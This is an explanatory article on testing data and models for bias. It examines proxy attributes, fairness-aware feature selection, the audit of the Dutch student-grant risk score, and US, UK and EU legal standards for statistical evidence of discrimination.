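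Those correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the COMPAS comparison covered only three attributes, and a random ordering of three items is right one time in six. Accuracy gaps also come partly from the labels. In the Adult data, far fewer women than men have a high income, so a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be right for 89% of women and 69% of men. The new method is also slow. Adult's 12 features form 4,096 possible sets, which took a laptop five hours to score. Training a model and testing it would usually be quicker.

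Evidence from images also suggests that a model's bias depends on the kind of bias in its training data. *Biased Heritage* (2025) altered training data for recognising facial expressions and found that bias measures for the data and for the models were strongly correlated overall. Models were affected more when an expression was associated with a demographic group than when a group had too few images.

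Rudoler and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They estimated the gap that would result from predicting with the true probability of the outcome for each combination of features, and compared it with the gap in a fitted model's estimates. Neither set of predictions used group membership.

| Gap in average estimated probability, in points | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | 18.0 | 17.8 |
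| Law school, white and other students | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Adult, high earners only | 7.2 | 10.1 |
| Law school, those who passed only | 13.5 | 12.7 |

The first two rows agree closely, but some agreement is expected because both columns rely on the same fitted model and test records. In simulations where the researchers knew the true gap, fitted models tended to understate it, especially when they had little training data. A model trained on a small sample can also learn a gap that does not exist in the wider population. For a lender that retrains its model every few months, the estimate for the data is a better guide to future versions than the estimate for the model, which describes the version now in use.

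### Whether a low score can clear a protected attribute

Pelegrina and colleagues' evidence does not support their broad claim that several attributes often considered sensitive do not lead to unequal results and that their use "should not be prohibited".

The median is an arbitrary threshold because it depends on the other columns in the file. In the Taiwanese data, several columns about past payments predict default very well and push the median up to 0.2789. An attribute with a score of 0.10 would count as sensitive in the other three datasets but not in that one. If someone added enough columns that don't predict default to the Taiwanese file, the median would fall and sex might count as sensitive, although nothing about the borrowers or their treatment had changed.

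The rule can miss disparities such as the one between men and women in the Adult data. Women's rate of high income is barely a third of men's, yet phi squared is only about 0.05, so sex falls below the threshold. The researchers still advised treating sex as sensitive in this dataset because the relationship column reveals it. On a reconstructed version of the data, Rudoler and colleagues' model predicted a high income 17.6 percentage points more often for men than for women. Its rate of correctly identifying high earners was also 12.2 points higher for men. These results conflict with the rule partly because none of the four measures Pelegrina and colleagues used compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction.

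A more basic objection is that both the score and the four measures assume that the recorded label is correct. In the earlier example of label bias among patients, equal numbers in the two groups received expensive treatment even though more people in group A were seriously ill, so the score between group membership and spending is zero. A model that predicted spending perfectly would make no errors by any of the four measures, and the method would not flag the attribute. Yet the model would miss 120 of the 300 ill patients in group A (40%) and 20 of the 200 in group B (10%).

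The 2024 paper more cautiously describes a high score as a sign that an attribute may lead to disparities, and leaves it to practitioners and subject experts to decide whether the attribute is sensitive. That is a reasonable use of the method. A low score can help an auditor decide what to examine first, but it can't show that an attribute is safe to use.

### Why deleting the attribute leaves the gap

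Suppose the lender, whose repayment rates are 45% for group A and 55% for group B, deletes the group column and instead gives the model a column recording whether each person lives in the east or west of the city. The east is home to 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and within each group the repayment rate is the same in both areas. The overall repayment rate is therefore 46% in the east and 54% in the west.

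With the same 50% cut-off, the model refuses everyone in the east and approves everyone in the west, so it approves 10% of group A and 90% of group B. Deleting the attribute has reduced the gap in approval rates from 100 points to 80 and accuracy from 55% to 54%. The address is connected with repayment only through group membership, but using it makes the model more accurate, so training gives it weight.

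Rudoler and colleagues' results show the same thing in real data, since their predictions on Adult did not use sex and still had an 18-point gap. They calculated that the conditional mutual information between sex and income, given the other features, was only 0.0008, so sex adds almost no information about income once a model has those features. Deleting the sex column would therefore barely reduce either accuracy or the gap.

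Deleting a protected attribute can make a model less fair. In *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked out several causal diagrams that fit the Adult data equally well, then generated artificial datasets from each. Removing the sex attribute reduced the difference in true positive rates by 13 points under one diagram and increased it by 9 points under another.

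### Choosing features with fairness in mind

Ordinary feature selection ignores the protected attribute. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) found that keeping only the features most useful for predicting the label often made models less fair, since a few features that encode a disparity could dominate. A selector that kept every feature significantly associated with the label had little or no effect on fairness. In a large dataset nearly every feature passes such a test, so this selector may have removed very few.

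One simple alternative ranks features by how well they predict the label, minus a penalty for how well they predict the protected attribute. *Metrics and methods for a systematic comparison of fairness-aware machine learning algorithms* (2020) uses this as a baseline, with scores that combine mutual information, a statistical test and a random forest. The user chooses the penalty's weight.

Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness*, use conditional tests instead. The user first names "admissible" features, through which the protected attribute may legitimately affect the outcome, such as the length of loan an applicant requests. The method then has two steps:

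1. It keeps any other feature that is independent of the protected attribute after controlling for some or all of the admissible features.
2. From the rest, it keeps any feature that is independent of the label after controlling for the admissible features and those already kept. An ideal model would have no reason to use such a feature, even if it reveals group membership.

The method discards any features that remain. Testing features in batches, and splitting a batch in half only if it fails, reduced the number of tests on the German credit data from 525 to 81. With 1,000 records and 1,000 artificial features, batch testing also wrongly dropped fewer than five features, compared with about 47 for one-by-one testing.

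Galhotra and colleagues measured the association between the protected attribute and the outcome, controlling for the admissible features. It fell from 0.03 in the Adult labels to 0.01 in the model's predictions, from 0.018 to 0.002 on German credit, and from 0.01 to zero on COMPAS. For COMPAS they had accepted prior convictions, age and the severity of the charge as admissible, and they report that a correlation between race and these features still affected the model's fairness. The zero therefore does not show that the model treated racial groups equally. The researchers also found that their models used several of the features kept in the second step, which an ideal model would have ignored.

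Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, test each candidate feature by training models with it. They choose features that maximise:

accuracy − weight × unfairness

Suppose a feature raises accuracy by 0.02 and unfairness by 0.01. The method would add the feature if unfairness had a weight of 1, because the score would rise by 0.01, but not if the weight were 4, because the score would fall by 0.02. Belitz and colleagues tried five weights from 0 to 4 on four datasets, with three types of model and six definitions of unfairness. Higher weights reduced unfairness in most combinations. They also reduced accuracy, but Belitz and colleagues considered the loss generally proportionate and acceptable. The method is a wrapper, because it trains models throughout, so it can't replace a check on the data.

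*Fair Causal Feature Selection* (Ling et al., 2023) compares both methods with its own, which uses conditional tests but does not need a list of admissible features. The table gives results for logistic regression on four of the paper's seven datasets. Each cell shows accuracy, then the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Belitz and colleagues | Galhotra and colleagues | Ling et al. |
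|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, sex | 67.9%, 24.2 points | 63.0%, 10.4 points | 57.2%, 3.5 points |
| German credit, age | 69.9%, 11.6 points | 69.8%, 7.2 points | 69.8%, 1.2 points |
| Taiwanese credit, sex | 79.7%, 3.1 points | 77.9%, 0 points | 77.9%, 0 points |
| School maths results, sex | 81.3%, 18.2 points | 82.1%, 9.5 points | 91.9%, 13.6 points |

Some of the models whose small gaps Ling et al. present as a success had learned almost nothing. In the Taiwanese data, 77.88% of clients did not default. The two models with no gap had exactly this accuracy, so they almost certainly predicted "no default" for everyone. In the German data, 70% of people count as good credit risks, and none of the three models was more accurate than simply approving every applicant. A selection method can always close the gap by removing all the useful information, so anyone judging it should compare its accuracy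 with that of a model that gives everyone the same answer.

### Which checks to repeat after training

Nobody can yet calculate a model's disparities from its training data alone. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how training works, describes current fairness fixes as trial and error for this reason. The auditor therefore needs to repeat several of the earlier tests using the model's predictions instead of the recorded labels.

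| Check on the data | Matching check on the model |
|---|---|
| Do recorded outcomes differ by group? | Do approval rates differ by group at the cut-off the lender will use? |
| Do the features predict the label equally well in each group? | Do true and false positive rates differ by group? |
| Which features are proxies? | Do predictions change when the auditor alters or removes a proxy? |
| Are there gaps within branches, products or other subgroups? | Are there gaps in approvals and errors within the same subgroups? |

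These checks, too, need records that the model did not see in training. Comparing error rates takes more data than comparing approval rates, because each error rate covers only people with one value of the label. In Rudoler and colleagues' Adult results, the 95% interval for the gap in positive predictions was 2 percentage points wide. The interval for the gap in true positive rates was 8 points wide, because that rate covers only high earners.

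The proxy scores stay valid as long as the features and the population do not change. The checks on approvals and errors need repeating whenever the lender retrains the model or moves the cut-off. If the auditor doubts the labels, the error rates also need checking against other evidence, such as the laboratory results that researchers used to check the hospital program's cost predictions.

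## The audit of the Dutch student-grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is about €200 a month, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). From 2012 to 2023 the government's student-finance agency, DUO, gave every recipient a risk score to help it find students who claimed the larger grant while still living with their parents. People wrote the scoring rule by hand instead of training a model, but the tests used on training data also apply to a rule like this. Outside auditors examined it only after DUO had stopped using it.

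### How DUO scored and selected students

The score depended on type of education, age and distance from parents:

Risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor was 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels (1–2), 1.1 for levels 3–4, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points for age and distance ranged from 5 to 120, with the most for the youngest students living closest to their parents. The adjustment added at most 30 points for older students who had left home young and stayed at the same address. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk.

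An 18-year-old on a level 2 course who lived 800 metres from their parents scored 1.2 × 100 = 120. A 22-year-old university student who lived 100 km away scored 0.8 × 15 = 12. Education alone could change the category. At age 19 and a distance of 7 km, a level 2 student scored 78 and a university student scored 52.

The criteria came from workshops in 2010 and rested largely on staff experience and "common sense", according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). This was the first of two reports on the case by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias. DUO based the weights on data about 934 students but kept no record of how it had chosen them. If the students came from earlier targeted checks, the weights may have repeated that targeting.

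DUO's staff picked students for home visits by hand, working through regional lists roughly from the highest score to the lowest. They were instructed to exclude student houses and couples, and to look for students registered near their parents or at crowded addresses. The lists also showed each student's name. Contractors then visited the chosen addresses, and DUO decided whether the student had misused the grant.

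### The journalists' findings and the missing data

In June 2023, journalists from Investico, NOS op 3 and the Hoger Onderwijs Persbureau reported figures from lawyers who had represented 376 students in disputes with DUO over the grant. Of these students, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background. This was a strong reason to investigate, but the figures covered only students who had found a lawyer and couldn't show at which step the imbalance arose.

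DUO could not check the figure because it did not collect data on students' origins, which EU privacy law restricts. Algorithm Audit considered using public figures on the population of each postcode but rejected them, since students who live away from home may differ greatly from their neighbours. PwC, a consultancy hired by the education minister, did use postcode figures and concluded that the system had indirectly led to discrimination.

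In its first report, Algorithm Audit therefore tested whether the three criteria were related to misuse. DUO had checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, and found misuse by 3.6% and 3.8% of them. Using z-tests and Fisher's exact test, Algorithm Audit found no adequate support for age as a criterion. Education was significantly related to misuse in 2014 but not in 2017, and only some distance categories had a clear link with misuse. These results are weak evidence for or against the criteria, because the samples contained only about 14 and 11 cases of misuse.

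DUO considered its selection successful because the selected checks found misuse 38.9% of the time in 2014, far more often than unselected checks did. That rate resulted from both the score and the manual selection, so it doesn't show that each criterion was justified.

### How the groups' shares changed at each step

In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked DUO's files to its own records of where students and their parents were born. It released only counts for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these counts to follow the students who received the grant on 1 February 2014. A student has a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

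| Step in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Found to have misused the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% |
| Appealed | 1,290 | 85.2% |

The last row covers appeals from the whole calendar year, which is why it has more students than the row above.

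Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating, and 6.2 times as likely to be picked for a check. Manual selection therefore added more to the imbalance than the score did. Even among students rated high risk, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often.

The instructions probably explain part of this imbalance. Algorithm Audit had found earlier that students with the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average risk score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Distance from the parents counted in the score and again when staff chose from the list. The auditors saw no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but their work did not cover how the imbalance arose in manual selection.

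Algorithm Audit ran no significance tests on these figures because they described the whole population rather than a sample. A test can still be meaningful for a whole population, but chance is clearly not the explanation here, since comparing students with a non-European background to everyone else gives a chi-squared of about 2,800.

Phi and information gain, which measure the strength of the association, are easier to misread. DUO selected 3.2% of students with a non-European background and 0.5% of the others, but phi is only 0.11 and information gain only 0.006 bits. Both are lower than in the loan file because DUO selected only 1.1% of all students.

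The 2019 figures can mislead for a different reason. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating (0.9 times as likely). But the score needed the parents' address, which DUO often lacked for students born outside Europe, and those students went into an "unknown" category. Among students with a score, 48% of those with a non-European background were rated high risk, compared with 34% of the others. Staff again selected students with a non-European background more often, at 3.6 times the rate for students of Dutch origin.

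### What a proxy screen could have revealed in 2012

The counts from Statistics Netherlands can also be used to compare each scoring criterion with migration background. The table uses figures from 2014, when the average share was 22.0%.

| Criterion | Students given more points | Non-European share | Students given fewer points | Non-European share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Vocational levels 1–2 | 63.3% | University | 13.2% |
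| Distance from parents | 1 metre to 1 km | About 42% | 50 to 500 km | 11.1% |
| Age | 15 to 22 | Below 22% | 25 to 50 | 43.2% |

Education and distance both raised the scores of students with a non-European background. These students were also older on average, and the rule gave older students fewer points, but this did not cancel out the effects of education and distance.

The education and distance criteria also overlapped in the information they gave about students' backgrounds. Among university students living at least 50 km from their parents, 9.5% had a non-European background. Among students at vocational levels 1–2, the share was over half at any distance (57.5% within 1 km and 53.5% beyond 50 km). For these vocational students, education level alone gave most of the information that the two criteria gave together.

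DUO could have asked for similar tables before its first visit in 2012. It would have needed only the counts, not any individual's ethnic origin. It also would not have had to guess whether a future model would use the proxies, since the weights were written into the rule.

A pass-or-fail screen might still have missed the problem. For a group of this size, Sharma's proxy test with the odds factor of 19 used earlier flags a value only if the group makes up at least 84% of the people who have it, so all three criteria would have passed. Reducing the factor to 3 lowers the threshold to 46%, which flags vocational levels 1–2 but not students living within 1 km of their parents. Someone reading the tables would have seen both patterns immediately. Screening the criteria would not have revealed the effect of manual selection, which required a separate check of whom the staff picked.

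Nobody seems to have made the comparison. After another discriminatory algorithm contributed to a scandal over childcare benefits, DUO checked its own rule for direct discrimination and found none, but it apparently did not consider indirect discrimination. The criteria had been public since 2012, and Algorithm Audit found no evidence that parliament, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO about them. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, however, reports that DUO's own employees and lawyers had raised concerns about bias and that the agency did not investigate them properly.

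### Clustering students without group data

Most organisations can't get a statistics office to link their files to people's origins. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) uses the DUO case to test a method that doesn't need data on group membership. The method clusters people by their features and checks whether some clusters get worse results than others. An auditor can then examine who is in the clusters with worse results.

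The method starts with everyone in one cluster and repeats three steps:

1. It picks the cluster in which the outcome varies most, here the one with the most even mix of high-risk and other ratings.
2. It splits that cluster in two, putting together students who have the most features in common.
3. It keeps the split if both parts are large enough, and moves on to the next cluster.

Holstege and colleagues excluded the 34,050 students without a score, which left 214,599. They formed the clusters on 80% of the data and ran Pearson chi-squared tests on the other 20%, with a Bonferroni correction for the three clusters. FairTest also uses separate data for the search and the testing.

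They then used the counts from Statistics Netherlands to estimate each cluster's share of students with a non-European background.

| Main characteristics of the cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vocational students, closer to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |
| More students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| University students, mostly far from parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |

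The cluster with the most high-risk ratings also had the largest share of students with a non-European background. In the 2019 data, the method found two clusters. In one, 46% of students were rated high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background. In the other, 17% were rated high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background.

The clusters are an imprecise substitute for group data. The middle cluster contains more students with a non-European background (about 21,000) than the high-risk one (about 14,000) because it is much larger. If background made no difference to the ratings within each cluster, the score would have rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, and 18% of the others. The actual figures from the linked counts are 37% and 16%. The clusters therefore account for less than half of the gap, and an auditor who had only the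 clusters would have underestimated the gap.

The result also depends on the settings. An earlier run by Algorithm Audit used a different minimum cluster size. The high-risk rates were similar (53%, 21% and 3%), but the worst cluster contained only students at vocational levels 3–4. Investigating only that cluster would have missed levels 1–2, where the share of students with a non-European background was highest.

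### What the statistics did not settle

All three chi-squared tests on the clusters were highly significant, but this was almost inevitable with 42,920 students in the test data, because a sample that large makes even small gaps significant. In the middle cluster, 18.9% of students were rated high risk, compared with 20.8% of everyone else. That gap of 1.9 percentage points had a p-value below 0.000002.

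Another, more basic reason is that the clusters grouped students by education, age and distance, the same three criteria the rule used to calculate the score. Clusters that differ on these criteria will almost inevitably differ in their ratings, so the tests mainly confirmed that the rule worked as written. The tests would be more informative for a model whose workings the auditor can't read.

Holstege and colleagues had no individual records of migration background, but Statistics Netherlands had supplied the share of students with a migration background for each combination of education, age group and distance band. All students with the same combination fell into the same cluster, so the researchers could still estimate the share in each cluster. They could not examine how background, cluster and rating were related for individual students.

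No one could establish whether students with a non-European background misused the grant more often. DUO found far more violations in this group, which Algorithm Audit attributes largely to excessive checking. But extra visits alone would not explain why DUO recorded misuse by about 60% of visited students with a non-European background, compared with 17% of other visited students.

The difference may have arisen because staff had stronger grounds for suspicion when they picked these students, because DUO judged the evidence against them more harshly, or because misuse was more common among them. The auditors had no data on how the visits went. DUO didn't need hard evidence to withdraw a grant, and a few conversations with neighbours were sometimes enough, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*. DUO lost one in four of the cases that students took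 to court.

The random samples avoid selection bias but are too small to show whether misuse rates differ between the groups. A sample of 387 students would include about 85 with a non-European background, and perhaps three cases of misuse among them. The 95% margin of error for the difference in misuse rates would be roughly ±4.5 percentage points, which is larger than the overall misuse rate of 3.6%.

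All of this uncertainty would also have applied to a model trained on DUO's recorded violations. In the 2014 data, students with a non-European background were about 22 times as likely as other students to have a recorded violation, and the data don't show how much of that difference is due to the students' behaviour.

### Apology, court ruling and compensation

The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, halted use of the algorithm in June 2023. On 1 March 2024, after the PwC report and Algorithm Audit's first report, he and DUO's director-general apologised for indirect discrimination. The figures from Statistics Netherlands came out more than two months later, and Dijkgraaf told parliament that the bias seemed even stronger than the government had thought.

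On 29 October 2024 a district court annulled DUO's decision to withdraw a student's grant, because the agency had used a discriminatory risk profile to select the student for a check. The court held that evidence obtained this way was invalid, according to the timeline in Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*.

Two weeks later, on 11 November, the government announced that it would reverse all decisions based on the system and set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students. On the same day, the Dutch data protection authority published its finding that the algorithm was discriminatory and had breached EU privacy law. Amnesty International welcomed the compensation but objected that neither the government nor the authority had fully tested whether the criteria could be justified. It argued that DUO had also discriminated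 by social and economic position, because the rule gave vocational students higher scores whatever their origin. The ministry planned to develop a new risk-based system.

Erasmus Magazine's *DUO must re-examine the processing of personal data* reports that member of parliament Doğukan Ergin has since called for DUO to repeat an earlier check for data related to origin, such as birthplace or nationality. The grant profile contained no such columns, so a search for them would not have flagged it.

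In June 2026 a state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop using data-driven profiling in public services altogether, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). The commission warned that filtering people by postcode, education or income can easily introduce a prohibited distinction, and named DUO as an example.

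## What laws, regulators and audit tools ask for

Few laws name a statistical test, and most that name one apply it to decisions an employer or insurer has already made. Of the rules below, only the EU's AI Act specifically requires developers to examine training data for bias, and it lets them choose the test.

| Rules | Statistical measure | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US federal hiring guidelines | Impact ratio, with a threshold of 0.80 | Hiring decisions |
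| US courts in hiring cases | Significance tests, including chi-squared and Fisher's exact test | Hiring decisions |
| New York City's law on hiring software | Impact ratio, with no threshold | The software's selections or scores |
| New York State's insurance guidance | Suggests several, including impact ratios and z-tests | Insurers' data and models |
| Colorado's draft rule for life insurers | A significance test plus a minimum gap | Insurers' decisions |
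| EU AI Act | None named | Training, validation and test data |
| EU and UK discrimination law | Accepts statistics but sets no test | The rule or practice in dispute |

### The four-fifths rule and the US courts

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies issued in 1978. The guidelines tell employers to keep records of how their hiring procedures affect people by race, ethnic group and sex. If the whole process has no adverse impact, the agencies will usually not examine its separate stages. They could therefore miss a large gap at one stage, like the shortlisting gap at Barcelona's employment agency.

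Under the EEOC's text, a ratio above 0.80 may still count as adverse impact if the employer discouraged one group from applying, and a ratio below 0.80 may not count if a recruitment drive brought in candidates who were unlike the group's usual applicants. If an employer keeps no records, the agencies may infer adverse impact when it also has fewer members of a group than the labour market would suggest.

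According to Raghavan and Kim, courts treat a ratio below 0.80 as neither necessary nor sufficient to show disparate impact. Courts more often ask whether chance could explain the gap, using chi-squared or Fisher's exact test at a significance level of 10%, 5% or 1%.

Many expert witnesses take their threshold from *Castaneda v. Partida*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about grand juries in a Texas county. The Court suggested in a footnote that, in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" between the expected and observed numbers makes random selection doubtful. The county had summoned 870 people over 11 years. Mexican Americans made up 79.1% of its population, so random selection would have produced about 688 Mexican Americans, but only 339 were summoned. The standard deviation is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations.

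That calculation compares one sample with a known population share. Lorman's *Evaluating the statistical and economic significance of statistical evidence* explains that experts have since applied the same threshold of two or three standard deviations to other tests. For a two-by-two table, the number of standard deviations is the z-score, and its square is chi-squared. The threshold is therefore a chi-squared of 4 or 9, or a p-value of about 0.05 or 0.003. The loan file's result, 4.7 standard deviations, is well above both values.

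The result can depend on whom the court counts as a potential candidate. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, also from 1977, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a suburban St Louis district where 15 of 405 newly hired teachers were Black. Black people made up 15.4% of teachers in the area including the city, but 5.7% without it. The number of Black teachers hired was more than six standard deviations below the number expected from the first figure, but less than two below the number expected from the second. The Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide which comparison was right.

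The impact ratio and the significance test can also lead to opposite conclusions, as they did twice in *Waisome v. Port Authority of New York and New Jersey*, a 1991 appeal about police promotions. The case is on vLex, and the text of the ruling on Justia includes the promotion figures.

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Impact ratio | Standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the written exam | 50 of 64 (78%) | 455 of 508 (90%) | 0.87 | 2.68 |
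| Promoted | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 70 of 501 (14.0%) | 0.56 | 1.34 |

The exam met the four-fifths rule, but the gap in pass rates was statistically significant. The court considered that gap too small to matter in practice, partly because it would not have been significant if two more Black candidates had passed. The promotions failed the rule, but only five Black officers were promoted, so the gap in promotion rates could easily have arisen by chance.

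Showing a gap that is both large and statistically significant is only the first step in a case. The employer can then defend its procedure by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the claimant can win by identifying an alternative that meets the employer's needs and disadvantages the group less.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as possible. The EEOC has since stopped investigating complaints based on it, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, the housing department proposed a similar change, and the consumer finance regulator moved to remove it from its credit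 rules.

The fullest legal argument for these changes is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion on the main employment discrimination statute. It concludes that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to hire by race to avoid lawsuits. One of its examples is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.

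According to the opinion, an employer only has to show that its procedure rationally serves a valid business purpose. A claimant must prove that a specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it. Statistics are still one kind of evidence from which a court may infer intentional discrimination.

Other agencies soon followed. In July 2026, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations. HR Daily Advisor reports that the Labor Department repealed the contractor rules that included them, effective 26 October. The EEOC planned to finalise its repeal in November 2026 and put it into effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360 reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

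The statute has not changed. Congress wrote disparate impact into it in 1991, and private claimants and state agencies can still sue. The Justice Department's opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. Reporting both an impact ratio and a significance test for US hiring data is therefore still worthwhile, although federal agencies may take little interest in the results.

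In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. Burrows argues that disparate-impact law's test, whether a screening procedure measures what the job requires, is just as relevant to a program that scores CVs. The Justice Department objects mainly to what an employer does after finding a gap, but its opinion also treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the change is meant to alter the racial balance. An employer that removes a proxy from its data should therefore record any other reason for doing so, such as the feature's irrelevance to the job.

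### Rules in New York and Colorado

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers choose candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have checked the software within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law sets no pass mark and requires no significance test. An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

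If the software gives scores instead of yes-or-no results, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can hide a gap among the top scorers, who matter most to the employer. If half of each group scored above the median, the published impact ratio would be 1, even if the employer interviewed only the top 5% and nearly all of them were men.

Insurance rules come closer to the proxy tests. A 2021 Colorado law restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit histories, and of models built on it. The law's definition of unfair discrimination requires the data or model to correlate with a protected attribute. A high correlation is not enough, because the use must also produce a disproportionately negative outcome for the group, and that outcome must exceed what the insurer's losses and costs reasonably explain.

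In 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a testing rule for life insurers. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, then compare approval rates while controlling for certain other factors. They would have to investigate individual variables only if a gap was significant at the 5% level and at least 5 percentage points wide. The 15-point gap in the file of 1,000 loan applicants, measured without controls, would meet both conditions. The same gap among 100 applicants would not be significant, and a one-point gap among 100,000 would be too narrow.

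In 2024 guidance, New York State's insurance regulator asks insurers to check whether outside data acts as a proxy for a protected attribute. It suggests several measures, including the impact ratio, odds ratios and z-tests, but leaves the choice to insurers. Insurers may infer group membership by accepted statistical methods, but New York City doesn't allow estimated race or sex in its hiring audits.

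### The EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. High-risk systems include software that assesses creditworthiness or filters job applications. The article emphasizes systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as when a benefits agency's predictions determine whom it inspects next.

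The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Association tests can help with the bias examination, but they provide little evidence about whether the data meets these other requirements.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them until December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring and recruitment. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing standards on managing bias (prEN 18283) and dataset quality (prEN 18284). Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a developer who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The standards may therefore influence the choice of tests more than the Act does.

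### Access to data on protected groups

EU privacy law specially protects data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so comparing women and men faces fewer legal obstacles than comparing ethnic groups. The AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The July 2026 amendments widened this exception but still require the use to be strictly necessary. A developer who could get grouped counts from a statistics office, as DUO's auditors did, might find it hard to justify collecting individual records.

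UK law has a separate provision for equality monitoring. It lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to compare how they treat different groups, but not to make decisions about the individuals concerned.

In the United States, the EEOC is moving to collect less data. Since 1966 it has required companies with at least 100 employees to report their staff by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. In July 2026 the commission voted two to one to end the requirement (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It argued that the reports were costly and unnecessary for enforcement, and might encourage discrimination. It invited comments on the proposal until 24 August (EEOC, 2026).

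Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so an auditor couldn't use them to test hiring decisions. A separate proposal matters more because it would end employers' duty to keep records that let them analyze hiring procedures by race and sex. National Law Review advises employers to keep these records anyway, since they may need them to defend against a lawsuit.

An employer that has the data may still keep the results to itself. Swisher's *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* describes the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for over 100 jobs through Workday's screening platform, was rejected every time, and is suing the company for discrimination. In May 2026 a court refused to give him Workday's bias-testing data, accepting that the company's lawyers had selected it to give legal advice. The court left open whether he could get the underlying records. Swisher warns that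 companies now have a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, and some law firms already recommend it.

### Statistical evidence in EU and UK courts

EU law lets people use statistics to support a claim of indirect discrimination but sets no significance level. In *Enderby*, a 1993 case about the pay of speech therapists, the EU's Court of Justice said national courts should check whether the figures cover enough people and whether they reflect chance or short-term effects.

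The size and persistence of a gap matter as well. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the same court considered a UK rule that required employees to have two years' service before claiming unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement. In a workforce of millions, chance could not explain that gap, but the court said the figures did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified. It added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. Under later EU directives, the test is whether a rule puts a group at a "particular disadvantage", which a claimant can sometimes show without statistics.

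In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that claimants did not have to explain why a promotion test put their group at a disadvantage. Ethnic minority candidates had passed the test at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates. The probability of such a gap arising by chance was 0.1%, but nobody knew what caused it. The claimants did have to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had suffered that disadvantage themselves, and the employer could still try to justify the test.

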